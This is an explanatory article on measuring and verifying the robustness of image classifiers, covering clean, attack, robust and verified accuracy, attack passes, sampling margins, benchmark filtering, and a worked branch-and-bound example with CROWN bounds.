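# Verified accuracy and clean accuracy on neural networks not trained for verification

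## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and verified accuracy

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a set, instead of testing it on a sample. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each image a label such as "truck" or "7". A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly. Its verified accuracy is the share it labels correctly and for which a program called a verifier has proved that no small change to the image would change the label. Verified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and it is often far lower, especially on networks not trained for verification. The gap can arise because small changes do alter some of the correct labels, or because the verifier fails to prove that a label is unaffected when it is.

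### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An image classifier receives each image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. Images in MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used in much of the early work, have 784 numbers each. The classifier is a function $f$ that maps such a list $x$ to one score per class, and it predicts the class with the highest score.

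In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found such changes by searching for those that most increased the network's error, and the same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different data. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a fast way to produce them and added them to the training data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels one picture "panda" and mislabels another that looks identical to the human eye.

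Proving anything about small changes to an input requires defining "small". The usual choice is a perturbation radius $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to each input value. Image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so a radius of 2/255 lets every colour value of every pixel move up or down independently by at most two steps. Even if only whole steps counted, a CIFAR-10 image would have about $5^{3072}$ permitted variants, too many to check one at a time.

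A network is locally robust at an image $x$ with correct label $y$ if it outputs $y$ for every permitted variant $x'$. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, treat this as a minimisation problem. Writing $B_\epsilon(x)$ for the set of permitted variants and $f_j$ for the score of class $j$, the worst-case margin is

$$m_\epsilon(x,y) \;=\; \min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \; \min_{j \neq y} \; \big( f_y(x') - f_j(x') \big).$$

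The bracketed term is the correct class's lead over a rival class. The inner minimum is over rivals and the outer one is over permitted variants of $x$, so $m_\epsilon(x,y)$ is the smallest lead anywhere in the set. If it is positive, the correct class stays ahead throughout the set and the network is locally robust at $x$. If it is negative, some permitted variant is an adversarial example.

Computing this minimum exactly is hard, so in practice people compute upper and lower bounds on it. An attack searches for a variant with a low margin, most often by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the network's error and moves it back into the permitted set whenever it leaves. Each variant an attack tries has a margin at least as large as the minimum, so attacks give upper bounds on $m_\epsilon$. Verifiers compute lower bounds. Suppose,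 hypothetically, that the correct class leads by 1.8 on the original image and the true worst-case margin is 0.4. An attack might find no margin lower than 0.6, and a crude verifier might show only that the margin cannot fall below −0.7. The network is robust at this image because the true minimum is positive, but neither bound proves it.

### Four accuracies

Counting over a test set turns the question about one image into a percentage. Clean accuracy counts the images the network labels correctly when nothing is changed. Robust accuracy counts those it labels correctly under every permitted perturbation, which is the quantity one would like to know and usually does not. Attack accuracy counts the images still labelled correctly after whatever attacks somebody has tried, and verified accuracy counts the correctly labelled images that come with a proof. All four are shares of the whole test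 set, including the images the network gets wrong to begin with. They always stand in the same order:

$$\text{verified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attack accuracy} \;\le\; \text{clean accuracy}.$$

Verified accuracy is at most robust accuracy if the verifier is sound, meaning that every image it proves robust really is robust. Robust accuracy is at most attack accuracy because a robust image survives all permitted attacks, including those tried. Attack accuracy is at most clean accuracy because it counts only the correctly classified images that survive the attacks. These inequalities are guaranteed only when all the numbers are for the same network, radius and test images, but published tables do mix image sets.

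Li and colleagues describe attack and verification as approaching one value from opposite sides, and note that an attack strong enough to find an adversarial example whenever one exists would itself amount to complete verification. Papers on new verifiers often report both bounds. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which introduced a widely used verifier, lists verified accuracy beside an upper bound from PGD, and *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) still does so. Reporting both is useful because the gap between them shows how much remains unknown.

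Papers use different names for these measures. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) calls robust accuracy "true adversarial accuracy" and verified accuracy "provable adversarial accuracy", which it defines as the share of inputs a verifier can prove robust within an allotted time. "Certified accuracy" is another common name for verified accuracy. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "robust accuracy" for the share a verifier certifies, which can be lower than robust accuracy as defined above. Readers comparing papers therefore have to check how each figure was computed rather than rely on its name.

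### Where the missing images go

Each test image ends up in exactly one of four groups. The network misclassifies it outright; or somebody finds an adversarial example, so that the image is refuted; or the verifier proves it robust; or the image is correctly classified and stays unresolved, with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Clean accuracy is the last three groups together and verified accuracy is the proved group alone. Subtracting gives

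$$\text{clean accuracy} - \text{verified accuracy} \;=\; \text{refuted share} + \text{unresolved share}.$$

This equation is true by definition, provided that both shares on the right are fractions of the full test set. It is still the most useful one to keep in mind when reading a verification result, because the two terms on the right mean very different things. A refuted image is evidence against the network, since the adversarial example exists and anyone can run it, while an unresolved image shows only that the tools could neither find an adversarial example nor prove that none exists.

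Take 100 invented images and two invented networks.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 6 | 6 |
| Refuted | 24 | 62 |
| Proved robust | 30 | 30 |
| Unresolved | 40 | 2 |
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Verified accuracy | 30% | 30% |
| Robust accuracy lies between | 30% and 70% | 30% and 32% |

A paper that reported only clean and verified accuracy would give the same two numbers for both networks. Yet network B is certainly fragile, with counterexamples for 62 of its 94 correct answers. Network A's robust accuracy might be more than twice its verified accuracy, or it might be no higher, since all 40 unresolved images could turn out to have adversarial examples. The width of the interval in the bottom row always equals the unresolved share.

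Attack accuracy can be higher than the top of that interval. If attacks had refuted 20 of network A's images and the verifier had then found counterexamples for four more, its attack accuracy would be 74%, but the top of the interval would be 70%.

The identity no longer holds if unresolved cases are left out of the count. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies a verifier to small sub-networks called circuits, reports robustness statistics only for the batches on which the check finished. This has little effect on its main results, where timeouts were 1% to 5%. Excluding unresolved cases for network A would raise the verified share from 30 in 100 to 30 in 60.

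### Standard, adversarial and certified training

The size of the unresolved share depends heavily on whether the network had standard, adversarial or certified training. Standard training reduces the error only on unmodified examples. Adversarial training runs an attack during training and reduces the error on the perturbed examples that the attack finds. Certified training computes, for each training example, a guaranteed upper bound on the error anywhere within the radius, and reduces that bound.

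Adversarial training and certified training both aim to reduce the worst-case loss, the highest error any permitted perturbation could cause. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) explains that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on this loss, since an attack may miss the worst perturbation, while certified training minimises an upper bound. The true worst-case loss may be higher than the lower bound, so a verifier can't use that bound to prove robustness. Certified training makes proofs easier because a verifier must show that the upper bound is below a threshold. However, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that networks trained this way generally do far worse on clean images.

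"Without certified training" covers both adversarially trained and standard-trained networks. An adversarially trained network has learned to withstand attacks, so it presumably has a good deal of robustness for a verifier to find. Standard training doesn't prepare a network for attacks, so little can be inferred about standard-trained networks from results on adversarially trained ones, and many published results cover only the latter. Some authors also use "standard accuracy" to mean clean accuracy regardless of how the network was trained, so the term doesn't necessarily indicate standard training.

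### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Verified accuracy also depends on the verifier. An incomplete verifier replaces the network with a relaxation, a simpler over-approximation whose outputs are easy to bound. These outputs include everything the real network can produce, plus some things it cannot. If none of them is a wrong answer, the image is proved robust. If one is, it may come from the real network or only from the relaxation, and the verifier cannot distinguish the two cases. The bound of −0.7 in the invented example above is an instance of the second case.

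A complete verifier decides every query, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. Most current ones use branch and bound. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes this method as repeatedly splitting the problem until the verifier has certified every part or found a real counterexample in one of them. Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers can certify high robustness for models with strong empirical defences such as adversarial training, at least for small models, whereas most incomplete verifiers cannot. The same network can therefore have different verified accuracies under different verifiers.

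A complete verifier may need the unlimited time that its definition allows. Most of the networks in this literature use ReLUs, units that pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If the permitted perturbations can push a ReLU's input to either side of zero, the verifier may have to consider both cases, so forty such units allow about a trillion combinations. Bounding techniques avoid most of these in practice, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve it in reasonable time as networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Accepting an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty. Li and colleagues cite a theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete one could.

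So everyone sets a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it returns "unknown". Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit, complete verifiers behave like incomplete ones and resolve only a fraction of queries, but have the advantage of resolving more when given more time. The limits vary widely. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* allowed 45 seconds of branch and bound per query, while *Knowing When to Stop* (2019) allowed half an hour per image for a model that outputs sequences. As expected, the latter found proofs at small radii and successful attacks at large ones, and left the status of a large share of samples unknown. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, defines each problem by a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,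 2026), a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points and a timeout earns none.

A verifier can sometimes resolve every sample within the time limit. Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at a radius of 0.1. Their verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the samples and proved the rest robust, so robust accuracy was 95.62%. In a speed test at the same radius, on a network from certified training, it again resolved every sample, averaging about 3.5 seconds per image.

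### Fragile network or failed proof?

Verified accuracy can be low because the network is fragile or because the proof failed. To compare the two directly, we can use the competition report's figures for clean accuracy, verified accuracy and timeouts on networks from certified training, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The refuted share below is clean accuracy minus verified accuracy and timeouts, assuming every timeout was on a correctly classified image.

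| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Verified | Unresolved | Refuted | Robust accuracy between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, radius 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7, radius 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% | 60.28% and 74.61% |
| CNN-7, radius 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% | 35.49% and 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7, radius 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% | 34.60% and 35.92% |

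At the smaller radius, the wide network's verified accuracy is almost six points lower. The refuted shares are nearly equal, though, and the whole difference comes from unresolved inputs, so the wide network could be the more robust of the two. At the larger radius, counterexamples account for nearly all of the gap between clean and verified accuracy, so the verified figure is close to the network's true robust accuracy. These networks were trained with a method meant to make proofs easy.

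Xiao and colleagues compared two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255. The first had an attack accuracy of 31.28% and a verified accuracy of 7.09%. The second, trained with an added penalty designed to reduce the number of case splits needed for verification, had an attack accuracy of 26.78% and a verified accuracy of 20.27%. The first network had the higher attack accuracy, but the second had nearly three times the verified accuracy. Either network could be more robust, since the first network's robust accuracy could lie anywhere from 7.09% to 31.28%.

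The clearest example is an MNIST network trained adversarially, with nothing done to make verification easier. Its clean accuracy was 99.17%, and its accuracy under a PGD attack was 95.04%. Verification was so slow that it was tried on only the first 100 test images, with a limit of one hour each. The verifier proved 19 of them robust and ran out of time on 77. The other four were either misclassified or had an adversarial example. A similar network, trained with two ordinary techniques for removing superfluous weights, had almost the same accuracy under attack, 95.38%, but the verifier proved 89.13% of the images robust with a limit of two minutes each. The results for the first network establish only that its robust accuracy on those 100 images is between 19% and 96%, so they don't show that the second network is more than four times as robust.

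## Choosing the radius, the attack and the test images

A sound verifier can prove that a network is robust on an image only if it really is. The perturbation radius affects how many images meet that condition, and the choice of test images affects how widely the result applies. An attack run beforehand can show that no proof exists for some of those images, and occasionally for all of them.

### The radius

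The usual radius for attacks on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) gives it as the limit in the most commonly reported task of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by attack accuracy. Nearly all the networks on the leaderboard had adversarial training or some other defence. The network in last place, a large residual network (WideResNet-28-10) with standard training and no defence, has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and an attack accuracy of 0.0%.

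Its verified accuracy at this radius is therefore 0.0% too, with any sound verifier and any time limit. An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 on the same leaderboard, also trained on 20 million synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 92.44% and an attack accuracy of 67.31%, so the architecture is not the cause.

The radius must be much smaller for a verifier to have anything to prove on a standard-trained CIFAR-10 network, and even 3/255 may be too large. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) collected 79 networks from the verification literature and tested each on 100 images at nine radii between 0.004 and 0.04, concentrating on 0.012, about 3/255. At that radius, at least one of three GPU verifiers found a counterexample for 2,262 of 2,500 network-image pairs on CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, and a proof for 102. For 2,500 such pairs on MNIST,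 the same verifiers found 128 counterexamples and 2,180 proofs. His collection mixes training methods, so these counts are weak evidence about standard training in particular, but they do show that the share of pairs that can be verified at a given radius can differ greatly between datasets.

The result can also change very quickly with the radius within a single data set. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) gave ten small residual networks standard training on MNIST, stopping each at 99.4% test accuracy. The networks differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They then ran α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021, on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image. On average it proved 81.6% of the images robust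 at radius 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, the smallest and largest of these radii differ by about half of one brightness step. A paper that reported only one radius could have given any of these three figures for the same networks.

Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that sorted photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost. The average proved share fell from 77.3% at radius 0.0003 to 39.1% at 0.0009. If these radii are also on the 0-to-1 scale, the largest is less than a quarter of one 8-bit brightness step. The proofs are then about the network as a function of real numbers, and an attacker who had to save the altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit file could not make a change that small. Le and Cao also define robustness as an unchanged prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. This hardly matters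 on MNIST, but the frost networks were right on only about 84% of their test images, so their proved share could be higher than their verified accuracy.

### Critical radii and robustness distributions

One can avoid choosing radii in advance by asking, for each image, how large a perturbation the network withstands. The critical radius $\epsilon^*_i$ of image $i$ is the largest radius at which the network is locally robust there. Robust accuracy at every radius then follows from the list of critical radii:

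$$\text{robust accuracy at } \epsilon \;=\; \frac{\text{number of correctly classified images with } \epsilon^*_i \ge \epsilon}{\text{number of test images}}.$$

Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at $\epsilon = 0$ and never increases as $\epsilon$ grows. Verified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy at one value of $\epsilon$.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) estimated critical radii for twelve fully connected ReLU networks with standard training on MNIST. The networks came from the verification literature and had test accuracies from 75.7% to 99.6%. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, dropped those it misclassified, and searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399.

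Their search can skip some radii because a proof at one radius also covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger one. Suppose the search begins with two parallel queries, at 0.133 and 0.267. If the verifier finds a counterexample at 0.133, the program cancels the redundant query at 0.267. The next two queries might be at 0.045 and 0.089. A proof at 0.045 and a counterexample at 0.089 would place the critical radius between them, and the search continues until it has a proof and a counterexample at neighbouring grid points. If a query runs out of time or memory, the search continues with other radii, and the gap between the largest proved radius and the smallest refuted one may stay wider than one grid step. Bosman and colleagues recorded the largest proved radius, so their estimates err on the low side.

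Finding the critical radius took about twelve queries and three and a half hours of processor time per image, with an hour allowed per query. Failed queries widened the gap in only 61 of 2,301 cases. The average critical radius on test images ranged from 0.027 for the least robust network to 0.068 for the most robust, or roughly 7 to 17 brightness steps.

The ranking of the networks depended on the radius. Of the training images each classified correctly, one network was robust on 100% and another on 93% at a radius of 0.012. At 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. If misclassified images count as failures, the figures are about 99% and 86% at 0.012, and 49% and 61% at 0.04, so the order still reverses.

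For eleven of the twelve networks, a statistical test on samples of about 100 images did not reject a log-normal distribution of critical radii, meaning one in which their logarithms follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that one could therefore estimate a network's robustness from fewer images, but a test on samples of that size could easily miss a departure in the tails. They also found no significant difference in the distribution of critical radii between training and test images, or between 100 images and 400 others for five of the networks.

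An image that is hard to perturb for one network is often, but not always, hard to perturb for another. The rank correlation between two networks' critical radii averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. A set of images that is easy for one network may therefore be harder for another.

The method worked much less well on CIFAR-10, although Bosman and colleagues switched to α,β-CROWN and a coarser grid with steps of 1/255. For a standard-trained residual network, 19% of the images yielded no answer to any query, and failed queries left a wider gap for another 12%. For the same architecture after adversarial training, 60% of the images yielded no answer to any query. Some images on the standard-trained network had an estimated critical radius of zero, which means the search found no proof even at 1/255. Either an adversarial example exists at that radius or the verifier failed.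 Bosman and colleagues judged the CIFAR-10 distributions too poor to analyse further.

Many failed queries have been traced to radii close to an image's critical radius, the smallest at which the predicted class can change. At much smaller radii, the correct class scores far enough above the others that even loose bounds can prove robustness, and at much larger radii, adversarial examples are plentiful. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) deliberately uses this effect in its test cases, starting from a known point on the boundary where the predicted class changes and setting the radius just short of that point. The smaller the remaining distance, the tighter α,β-CROWN's bounds must be. A sweep over radii is therefore likely to spend the most time on those close to the critical radius of many images.

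### The attack pass

Because every refuted image is one the verifier cannot prove, it makes sense to run attacks first. The usual starting point is PGD. It begins at the original image or at a random point in the permitted set, and each step moves every input value by a fixed amount $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient of the loss $L$, the measure of the network's error:

$$x_{t+1} \;=\; \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big).$$

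The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. At a radius of 2/255, a value that started at 100/255 can go no higher than 102/255, so a step to 102.5/255 ends at 102/255. The attack repeats the step and projection, perhaps dozens of times, and checks the predicted label. If the label has changed, the image is refuted. If not, the attack can start again from another random point, because following the gradient may leave it stuck where the error is high but the label is still correct.

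A single attack can fail even when a network is not robust. Some defences leave a network with gradients that are close to zero or point in unhelpful directions, so PGD makes no progress. AutoAttack, the test used for the RobustBench ranking, is meant to catch such cases by running four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; one raises the ordinary loss and the other targets particular wrong classes. The third looks for the nearest point at which the label changes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. An image counts as surviving only if all four attacks fail.

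Even AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples. RobustBench lists a network with an unusual activation function that had an attack accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack. Running two of AutoAttack's attacks with more restarts lowered this to 7.40%. A small network with certified training has an attack accuracy of 32.64% and a verified accuracy of 32.24%, so its robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point.

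Running an attack first saves the verifier time. Suppose a network classifies 940 of 1,000 images correctly and a verifier may spend five minutes on each, for a total of up to 78 hours. If attacks taking a few seconds per image find adversarial examples for 700 of the 940, the verifier has 240 left and needs at most 20 hours. The attacks do not raise the verified accuracy that unlimited time would give, because no proof of robustness exists for any of the 700. But they allow a longer limit on each of the other 240 within the same total time. On standard-trained networks at the usual radii, attacks can save nearly all of the verifier's time, as with the network in last place on RobustBench, where running a verifier would be pointless.

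### How many images

Verification is slow enough that many studies test 100 or 200 images, and the resulting percentage is then an estimate of what the full test set would give. If the images are a random sample of size $n$ and the verifier proves a share $p$ of them, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a verified accuracy of 46% on 200 images, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/200} = \sqrt{0.2484/200} \approx 0.035$, which gives a 95% margin of 6.9 percentage points. The full-set figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 39% to 53%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The margin is 9.8 points on 100 images and 3.1 points on 1,000.

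These margins are too wide for comparing two verifiers on the same network and images. Suppose one verifier proves 92 of 200 images and the other proves the same 92 and six more. Their verified accuracies, 46% and 49%, are well within each other's margins, but easier images cannot explain the second verifier's lead. If the two were equally good, all six disagreements would favour the same verifier only about 3% of the time. To make this comparison, readers need the results for each image as well as the overall percentages.

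The formula also assumes that the images are drawn at random. Other people can easily reuse the first 100 images of a test set, but those images may not be typical. The mix of classes also matters. In a study of MNIST classifiers, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between the robustness distributions of different classes in most cases. A sample with too many images of a robust digit would therefore overestimate robustness.

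The margin also doesn't cover chance in training. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks whose clean accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. At radius 0.007, the standard deviation of the networks' proved shares was 28.9 points. All ten were tested on the same images, so the draw of images can't explain this spread. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.97 at all three radii. The different seeds had therefore produced networks that differed widely in how much a verifier could prove.

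The results for the frost networks are less clear. At radius 0.0006, their proved shares had a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and the correlation between halves was only 0.31. Le and Cao conclude that a seed with a high proved share may not keep it on new images. But for a share of 62% on 100 images, sampling alone gives a standard error of 4.9 points, so some of the apparent differences between seeds may be due to the choice of images.

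Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers that report improvements in certified robustness. The largest improvement in each ranged from about 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Their warning that such gains could be due to the seed is reasonable, though the problem may be smaller than their own results suggest. They measured standard-trained networks at radii where the proved share falls steeply, so a slight shift in a network's critical radii changes the result a lot. Networks trained for certification may vary less. For standard-trained networks, a result from one seed applies only to that network and should not be credited to the architecture or the training method.

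### Filtered image sets

Test sets for comparing verifiers often leave out some images on purpose. König notes that the 2022 VNN-COMP benchmarks excluded images that the network misclassified. This is sensible in a contest, since a verifier has nothing to prove on such images, but verified accuracy is a share of all test images, including the misclassified ones. One of the twelve MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues studied classified only 76 of its 100 test images correctly. If a verifier proved the network robust on half of those 76, the result would be 50% on the filtered set, but the verified accuracy would be 38%.

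Removing attackable and easy images distorts the figure further. In an invented example, a network misclassifies 60 of 1,000 test images, attacks find counterexamples for another 640, and a fast incomplete verifier proves 100 almost at once. A benchmark designer who wants hard problems keeps only the other 200. A complete verifier then proves 90 of these, finds counterexamples for 10 and times out on 100. It has solved 50% of the benchmark, since proofs and counterexamples both count as solved. The network's verified accuracy is 19%, because it includes both the 100 easy proofs and the 90 hard ones, divided by all 1,000 images. A reader can't work out the 19% from the benchmark result without knowing how many images the designer removed at each stage and why.

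A solve rate like this measures the verifier on problems chosen to be difficult for it. The rate also depends on the filter, and filtering with a faster incomplete verifier would leave a harder set and probably give a lower rate for the same network. Competition scores are even less like accuracies. Counterexamples earn as much credit as proofs, and under the 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, the best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100 however few problems it solved. The time limits on one benchmark can total at most six hours, which is enough for 21 images at 1,000 seconds per problem. An accuracy estimated from 21 randomly chosen images would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

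Adding images to a sample with too few successes can introduce the same bias. Bosman and colleagues had very few solved images for their CIFAR-10 networks, especially the adversarially trained ones. They chose not to add images that the verifier could handle, because that would have biased the sample towards images that are easy to verify.

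## How branch and bound proves one image robust

On MNIST or CIFAR-10, proving an image robust means proving that the correct class keeps a positive lead over each of nine rival classes. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that earlier verifiers such as Reluplex and Planet are special cases of branch and bound, although they came out of research on logic solvers. For one image and one rival class, the method has these steps:

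1. Run an attack. If it finds a permitted input with a negative margin, stop, because that input refutes the image.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole permitted set. If the bound is positive, stop, because the rival can never win.
3. Otherwise, split the problem into two subproblems that together cover every permitted input.
4. Compute a lower bound for each subproblem and discard those where it is positive.
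5. Split the remaining subproblems in the same way until none is left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

The verifier α,β-CROWN follows this order, as *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes. A subproblem with a positive lower bound contains no counterexample, so it can be safely discarded. The lower bound for the whole problem is the lowest among the subproblems, so Bunel and colleagues always split the subproblem with the lowest bound next.

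### ReLUs and unstable neurons

Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant, and then outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

A neuron is active if $z$ is positive and inactive if $z$ is negative. If no neuron switched between active and inactive within the permitted set, the network would be a linear function of the pixels there, and its lowest margin would be easy to find.

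For each neuron, the verifier computes bounds $l \le z \le u$ that hold for every permitted input. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is always active, and if $u \le 0$, it is always inactive. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier can't replace it exactly with a single linear function. A neuron that never switches can still count as unstable if its computed bounds are loose. How a network was trained strongly affects how many unstable neurons it has.

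### Three ways to bound a margin

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how the bounds work. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each take any value from −1 to 1, and the margin is

$$m(x) = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The true minimum margin is 0.5. If both neurons are active, their outputs add up to $2x_1$, which is at most 2, and if only one is active, its output is at most 2. An attack starting at (0.2, 0.1), where the margin is 2.1, would follow the gradient to $x_1 = 1$ and find the margin of 0.5, but it would not prove that this is the minimum.

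The cheapest lower bound comes from interval arithmetic. If a neuron computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ and the inputs lie in a box with centre $\hat{x}$ and half-widths $r$, then

$$w \cdot \hat{x} + b - |w| \cdot r \;\le\; z \;\le\; w \cdot \hat{x} + b + |w| \cdot r,$$

and the neuron's output lies between $\max(0, l)$ and $\max(0, u)$. The verifier applies this rule layer by layer. In the example, both neurons have inputs between −2 and 2 and outputs between 0 and 2, so the margin is at least $2.5 - 2 - 2 = -1.5$. The bound is loose because it allows both outputs to reach 2 at once. In fact the first reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and the second only when $x_2 = -1$.

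A relaxation that keeps track of how each neuron's output $h$ depends on its input avoids some of this. The usual one for an unstable neuron is the triangle relaxation:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

These three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between $l$ and $u$. With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the upper edge is $h \le z/2 + 1$. Substituting it for both neurons gives

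$$m(x) \;\ge\; 2.5 - \Big(\tfrac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1\Big) - \Big(\tfrac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\Big) \;=\; 0.5 - x_1 \;\ge\; -0.5.$$

This is better than the interval bound by 1 but still negative. At the input (1, 0), both neurons output 1, but the triangle allows each to output 1.5. The gap between the upper edge and the true ReLU is widest at $z = 0$, where it is $-ul/(u-l)$, or 1 in this example. Reluplex used a weaker relaxation, with the flat cap $h \le u$ instead of the sloping edge. It would give −1.5 here, no better than the interval bound.

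For a larger network, a linear-programming solver can find the lowest margin that all the triangles together allow. This is slow when a search needs thousands of bounds. Bunel and colleagues report that each linear program took more than two seconds on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, and 0.17 seconds on a smaller version with 1,226.

Linear bound propagation is much faster. The best-known version, CROWN, keeps one line above and one line below each unstable ReLU:

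$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

CROWN starts from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, and works backwards. An output with a negative coefficient lowers the margin most when it is large, so CROWN replaces it with the upper line. It replaces an output with a positive coefficient with the lower line. The result is a linear function of that layer's inputs, which are themselves linear functions of the outputs one layer earlier. CROWN repeats the substitution until it reaches the pixels and has a bound of the form $m(x) \ge a \cdot x + c$. If the original image is $x_0$ and the radius is $\epsilon$, the lowest value of this function over the permitted set is

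$$a \cdot x_0 + c - \epsilon \sum_i |a_i|.$$

In the example, $a = (-1, 0)$, $c = 0.5$, $x_0 = (0, 0)$ and $\epsilon = 1$, so the bound is −0.5, the same as from the triangle relaxation. CROWN uses only matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do for many subproblems at once. It needs $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron, which it can compute by the same procedure, treating each neuron as the network's output.

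### Choosing the slopes

Any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, but some slopes give much better bounds than others. Suppose a margin is $0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z/2$, with $z$ between −2 and 2. A slope of 0 gives the lower bound $0.5 - z/2$, and a slope of 1 gives $0.5 + z/2$. Both can fall to −0.5. With a slope of 1/2, the two terms in $z$ cancel, leaving 0.5, the true minimum.

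CROWN sets its slopes by a fixed rule, whereas α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible. The verifier can stop the ascent at any point because the bound is valid at every step. In the two-input example above, α-CROWN would not improve the bound, because both ReLUs have negative coefficients and the bound therefore uses only their upper lines.

### Five subproblems

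Since the best bound so far is −0.5, the verifier has to split. It chooses the first neuron and divides the inputs into those that make the neuron inactive ($x_1 + x_2 \le 0$) and those that make it active ($x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$). The neuron is exactly linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation.

If the first neuron is inactive, it outputs zero. The second outputs at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the verifier can discard this case. If the first neuron is active, it outputs $x_1 + x_2$, while the second keeps its relaxed upper line. The bound is then

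$$2.5 - (x_1 + x_2) - \Big(\tfrac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\Big) = 1.5 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2,$$

which falls to −0.5 at (1, 1). The second neuron's input at that point is exactly zero, where the triangle is loosest. Splitting this case on the second neuron removes the last relaxation. The margin is $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$ if the second neuron is inactive and $2.5 - 2x_1$ if it is active, and neither can fall below 0.5.

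| Subproblem | Lower bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No splits | −0.5 | Split on the first neuron |
| First inactive | 0.5 | Discard as proved |
| First active | −0.5 | Split on the second neuron |
| First active, second inactive | 0.5 | Discard as proved |
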